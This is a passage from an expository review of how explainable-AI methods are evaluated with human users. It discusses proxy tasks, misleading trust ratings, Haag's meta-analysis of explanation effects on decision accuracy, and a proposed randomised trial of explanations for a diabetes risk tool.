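Each test needs a safeguard against the shortcut in the last column. Suppose researchers plant errors in 10 of 50 patient records. A doctor who reports all 50 as faulty finds every error, so the score must also count the 40 correct records she rejected. A patient who enters 20 hours of exercise a week will remove almost any flag without knowing where the threshold lies. Researchers can prevent this by allowing only realistic changes or by asking for the smallest change that removes the flag.

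A test of learning should include cases that the AI gets wrong. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Gambetti, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Ellenrieder and others in which radiologists worked with either an accurate or an inaccurate AI, with or without explanations. The radiologists learned a little from the accurate AI alone and more when it came with explanations. They learned false things from the inaccurate AI, though explanations reduced this. A final test with only cases the AI handles well would miss this harm.

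### Why ratings and easier tasks can mislead

These tests take more work than a questionnaire, so many researchers instead ask participants how satisfied they are, how well they understand the system or how much they trust it. Others use a proxy task that is easier to run and that they expect to give the same result as the real one. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared both shortcuts with real decisions.

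Participants saw photographs of 24 meals and had to say whether fat made up at least a certain share of the nutrients. A simulated AI answered the same question and was right 75% of the time. It explained its answers with either photographs of four similar meals or a list of the main ingredients it had recognised. In the proxy task, 183 people saw the true fat content and predicted the AI's answer. In the real task, 102 other people judged the meals themselves. Of these, 65 had the AI's advice, with one kind of explanation for half of the meals and the other kind for the rest.

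| | Similar meals | Ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy task: share of people who preferred it | 62% | 38% |
| Proxy task: AI's answers correctly predicted | 64% | 64% |
| Real task: share of people who preferred it | 37% | 63% |
| Real task: correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Real task: correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People preferred the similar meals in the proxy task but the ingredient lists in the real one. The proxy task's results also didn't indicate that the two explanations would differ in how well they exposed the AI's errors. In the real task, people trusted the ingredient lists more, yet they followed wrong advice 52% of the time with them, compared with 37% with similar meals. They felt they understood the AI about equally well with both. A designer who relied on any of these ratings would have chosen the worse explanation or seen no difference.

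Overall accuracy would not have helped her much either. Because the AI was right on three quarters of the meals, the figures in the table give an overall accuracy of about 74% for similar meals and 73% for ingredients. The difference appears only when researchers look separately at the meals the AI got wrong.

Buçinca and colleagues attribute the reversal to mental effort. People must study the explanation to predict the AI's answer, but when judging a meal they can skip it and accept the AI's advice. Participants in the proxy task found the ingredient lists more demanding, so people in the real task may have avoided studying them. This remains a guess, because the researchers did not measure effort in the real task. The two experiments also differed in other ways, such as the wording of the explanations. However, the researchers repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

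If a doctor wants to know in advance which patients the diabetes tool will flag, testing whether the doctor can predict the tool's answers directly measures whether the explanation meets that goal. For users with other goals, the same test is only a proxy.

The way researchers observe people can also change the result. When eleven other participants did the real task while thinking aloud, eight preferred explanations that showed similar meals, as people had in the proxy task. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that talking about the explanations made participants pay more attention to them. If so, the intensive-care clinicians who thought aloud while using Wang and colleagues' diagnostic aid may have studied its explanations more closely than they would on a normal shift.

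An explanation can receive higher trust ratings because it misleads. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which participants trusted a biased model almost ten times more when given misleading explanations than when given truthful ones that revealed the bias.

### Identifying an agent's goal

Ratings were also a poor guide in a test with a video game. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained four agents to play Ms. Pac-Man by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect rewards. One agent got rewards for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and ghosts, and one for surviving. The fourth got penalties for staying alive, so it tried to lose a life quickly.

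The researchers showed 100 people moments from the game, each with an explanation of the agent's behaviour, and asked which of the four goals the agent was pursuing. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Explanation | Goal correctly identified | How well it helped people understand the goal, in their own view (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation | 53.0% | 3.56 |
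| Text and chart of the rewards it expects | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Text describing its next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Heatmap of what influenced its next action | 22.5% | 3.23 |

The video got the highest rating and the best result. The description of the next action was rated almost as highly, but people who read it did little better than chance. The expected rewards got the lowest rating but the second-best result. Confidence was no more reliable than the ratings, as people who read the next-action text were right in only 21% of the 48 answers they felt very confident about.

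People who saw the reward chart identified the agent whose goal was to lose a life 50.5% of the time, but were close to chance on the other three goals. That agent was the only one with negative rewards, so people could identify it by the minus sign. The study also had no group that saw the game without an explanation. Chance is an imperfect substitute for that baseline because people do not guess evenly. Those who read the next-action text chose "survive" far more often than "eat energy pills and ghosts".

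### Which groups to compare

To interpret a test score, researchers need to know how people would have done without the explanation or the AI's advice. In the real task with the meals, people without any AI were right 46% of the time, those with the AI's advice alone 68%, and those with advice and explanations 74%. Advice alone was already associated with a gain of 22 percentage points, so an experiment with only the first and last groups could have led readers to credit the explanations with the full 28-point gain. The comparison groups had only 18 and 19 people, so the exact split is uncertain. Even with explanations, people did no better than the AI would have done by itself.

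A third comparison group gets the same content in another format, such as a bar chart's numbers written out in sentences, so that researchers can tell whether the chart itself helped. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) describes a study that compared a narrative explanation with one in bullet points. The format affected mental effort, confidence and trust, but these measures don't show which version led to better decisions.

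The right comparison group depends on the explanation's goal. People can't be expected to predict the outputs of an AI they have never seen, so in a test of prediction the comparison group should study the same cases and outputs without explanations. In a test of learning, the comparison group should practise without the AI and be told the correct answers.

### What 27 articles add up to

Single experiments are often too small to settle whether explanations improve decisions. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combines the results of 33 studies from 27 articles in a meta-analysis. All 33 measured the share of correct decisions in classification tasks, such as deciding whether a review is positive or negative. Of the 444 articles assessed in full, Haag rejected 101 because they did not measure how well people did the task and 82 because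 they had no suitable comparison group.

Haag expressed each result as a standardised mean difference, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread between individuals. If accuracy typically varies by 10 percentage points between people, an effect of 0.5 is a gain of 5 points. I² is the percentage of the variation between results not due to sampling error.

| | Explained AI against no support | Explained AI against AI alone |
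|---|---|---|
| Participants | 4,589 | 7,706 |
| Effect (95% interval) | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) |
| I² | 86% | 50% |
| Effect without the most extreme results | 0.40 (0.21 to 0.60) | 0.10 (0.04 to 0.16) |
| I² without the most extreme results | 84% | 15% |

People made better decisions with AI predictions and explanations than on their own, but most of the benefit seems to come from the predictions. Adding explanations improved decisions by 0.09 standard deviations, or about 0.9 percentage points if accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 points. A meta-analysis of nine articles from 2022 had found a similarly small effect, which was not statistically significant.

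Even this small gain may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, the risk that flaws in its design or reporting distorted the result. The most common concern was that researchers had not described how they assigned people to groups or checked that the groups were alike at the start. Seventeen studies had a low risk, twelve raised some concerns and four had a high risk. The table gives the added effect of explanations over AI alone, first by risk of bias and then by type of explanation.

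| Subgroup | Effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| Some concerns | 0.11 | −0.04 to 0.25 |
| High risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |
| Feature attributions | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| Examples | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| Counterfactuals | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

Studies with a higher risk of bias reported larger benefits, and the differences between the three risk levels were statistically significant (p = 0.02). Haag also calls the result for the middle level significant, although its interval includes zero. Without the high-risk studies, the overall effect fell to 0.07, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.15, and was no longer significant. The comparison with no support did not show this pattern. The effect was 0.62 in low-risk studies and 0.37 in those with some concerns, and the difference could be due to chance. Haag found no sign that researchers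 had left disappointing results unpublished.

### Does the type of explanation matter?

Attributions are the only type whose interval excludes zero, but this doesn't show that they work best. The three types did not differ significantly (p = 0.49), and the intervals for examples and counterfactuals include effects larger than the one estimated for attributions. The grouping is also coarse, as Haag counted Anchors rules as counterfactuals even though the two are nearly opposites.

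The result weakens the claim that one type of explanation is generally better for making decisions. The analysis does not test whether matching the type to the user's goal helps, because every study in it measured the same outcome, correct classifications. Haag excluded 19 articles in which people did not have the explanation during the task, for example because it came afterwards to help them learn, and 15 in which people had to predict the model's output. Those articles are relevant to learning and prediction, two of the goals for which designers recommend different explanations.

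Haag suggests that explanations help when they fit the task, in line with cognitive fit theory. This is plausible, but the analysis did not rate how well each explanation fitted its task. Any such effect is also probably limited within these studies, because little unexplained variation remained after Haag removed the five most extreme of the 68 comparisons with AI alone. However, noise in small studies can hide real differences.

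To test matching, researchers have to try at least two types of explanation on at least two goals. These invented results show what they would look for:

| | Planted errors found | Flags removed |
|---|---|---|
| Attributions, with each value beside its bar | 60% | 30% |
| Counterfactuals | 40% | 50% |

Each type is 20 points better than the other for one of the goals, but both average 45%, so a researcher who combined the two tasks would conclude that the type makes no difference. If attributions had been better for both goals, the designer could choose them without considering the goal.

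### A trial of the diabetes tool

Such a trial could assign 300 doctors at random to five groups of 60. All of them see the same patient records, and the groups differ in what comes with each record:

1. nothing else
2. the tool's risk estimate and flag
3. the estimate, the flag and a bar chart of attributions with the patient's values
4. the same as the third group, but with the attributions and values in sentences
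5. the estimate, the flag and a counterfactual.

In the first task, the doctors decide whether each of 40 past patients had diabetes. Later blood tests established the correct answers, and the tool is wrong about 10 of the patients. Comparing the second and third groups shows what the attributions add to the advice, and comparing the third and fourth shows whether the chart matters. The researchers count over-reliance and under-reliance separately.

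In the second task, the doctors check 20 other records against the laboratory reports and the patients' questionnaires. Five of the records contain a planted error. For example, the record of the 58-year-old woman whom the tool put at 42% could list 4 hours of exercise because somebody mistyped the 0.4 on her questionnaire. With the correct figure, the tool would give her 68% and flag her. The doctors have to find such errors without rejecting the 15 correct records.

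In the third task, groups two to five propose a change that would remove a patient's flag, and the researchers run it through the tool. For the patient with the 69% risk, a counterfactual that recommends 4 hours of exercise would already provide the answer, which is fine if she can follow the advice. To make the task harder, the researchers could add that a bad knee limits her to 3 hours. The doctor would then have to find a second change, such as a lower BMI.

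If matching helps, the third group should do best at finding errors and the fifth at removing flags. The researchers should publish this prediction before they start, so that they can't choose a favourable comparison afterwards. They could also ask every doctor how useful the explanation was, and check whether the highest-rated explanations also led to the best results on the tasks.

A comparison of two groups of 60 doctors has about an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.5. Detecting an effect of 0.09, Haag's estimate for explanations in general, would take about 1,900 doctors per group. The trial could therefore detect a large benefit from matching, but it would be too small to show whether explanations slightly improve doctors' decisions.

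### How researchers evaluate clinical systems

Most evaluations in medicine fall well short of this. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues reviewed 82 studies in which people used explanations from working AI models in healthcare. Of these, 33 measured understanding, about 30 measured trust and 23 measured performance. Fifty concerned decision support, but only 17 of those measured how well people did the task. None was about getting a system to behave as the user wants, which is the review's closest category to the goal of control.

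Researchers usually relied on participants' own judgement of their understanding. In 17 studies they only asked participants how well they understood, and in two they used questionnaires to test participants' picture of how the model worked. In another study, most experts found the charts easy to read and could name the main features, but still did not understand how the model worked. Testing whether people can read a chart therefore does not show whether they understand the model.

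Many of the studies were also too small to answer their research questions. The average was 34.5 participants, and 21 of the 41 purely quantitative studies had 16 or fewer. If researchers split 34 people into two groups, they have a good chance of detecting an effect only if it is about one standard deviation or larger, which is more than ten times Haag's estimate. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues recommend a thorough qualitative study when few clinicians are available. Such a study can show how clinicians use an explanation, but not whether it improves their decisions.

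Gambetti and colleagues found that researchers evaluated 17 clinical decision-support systems mainly with surveys, interviews and think-aloud sessions, mostly in simulated settings. Twelve of the evaluations had fewer than 30 participants, and none systematically assessed what patients thought of the explanations. In one study of a system for predicting sepsis, 78% of physicians' ratings of the LIME explanations were favourable, although the explanations were inconsistent.

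*Evaluating Explanation Performance for Clinical Decision Support Systems for Non-imaging Data* (Roychowdhury, Lanfranchi and Mazumdar) reviews 22 studies of systems that do not rely on medical images. Researchers used subjective measures more often than objective ones. Most of the objective measures were calculations about the explanation itself, such as how closely it matches the model, so they don't show what users can do with it. Some studies looked at behaviour and found that participants were about as likely to follow wrong advice as right advice, which a satisfaction survey would not reveal.

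Studies outside medicine tend to be larger. In *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, Zhang, An and colleagues (2025) reviewed 121 user studies from many fields, which averaged 95 participants. They mention only one field experiment, in which people used a system for four days. They sort the measures into six classes, five of them subjective. The only objective class covers whether and how people engaged with an explanation, but a user can spend a long time on one without getting closer to her goal.
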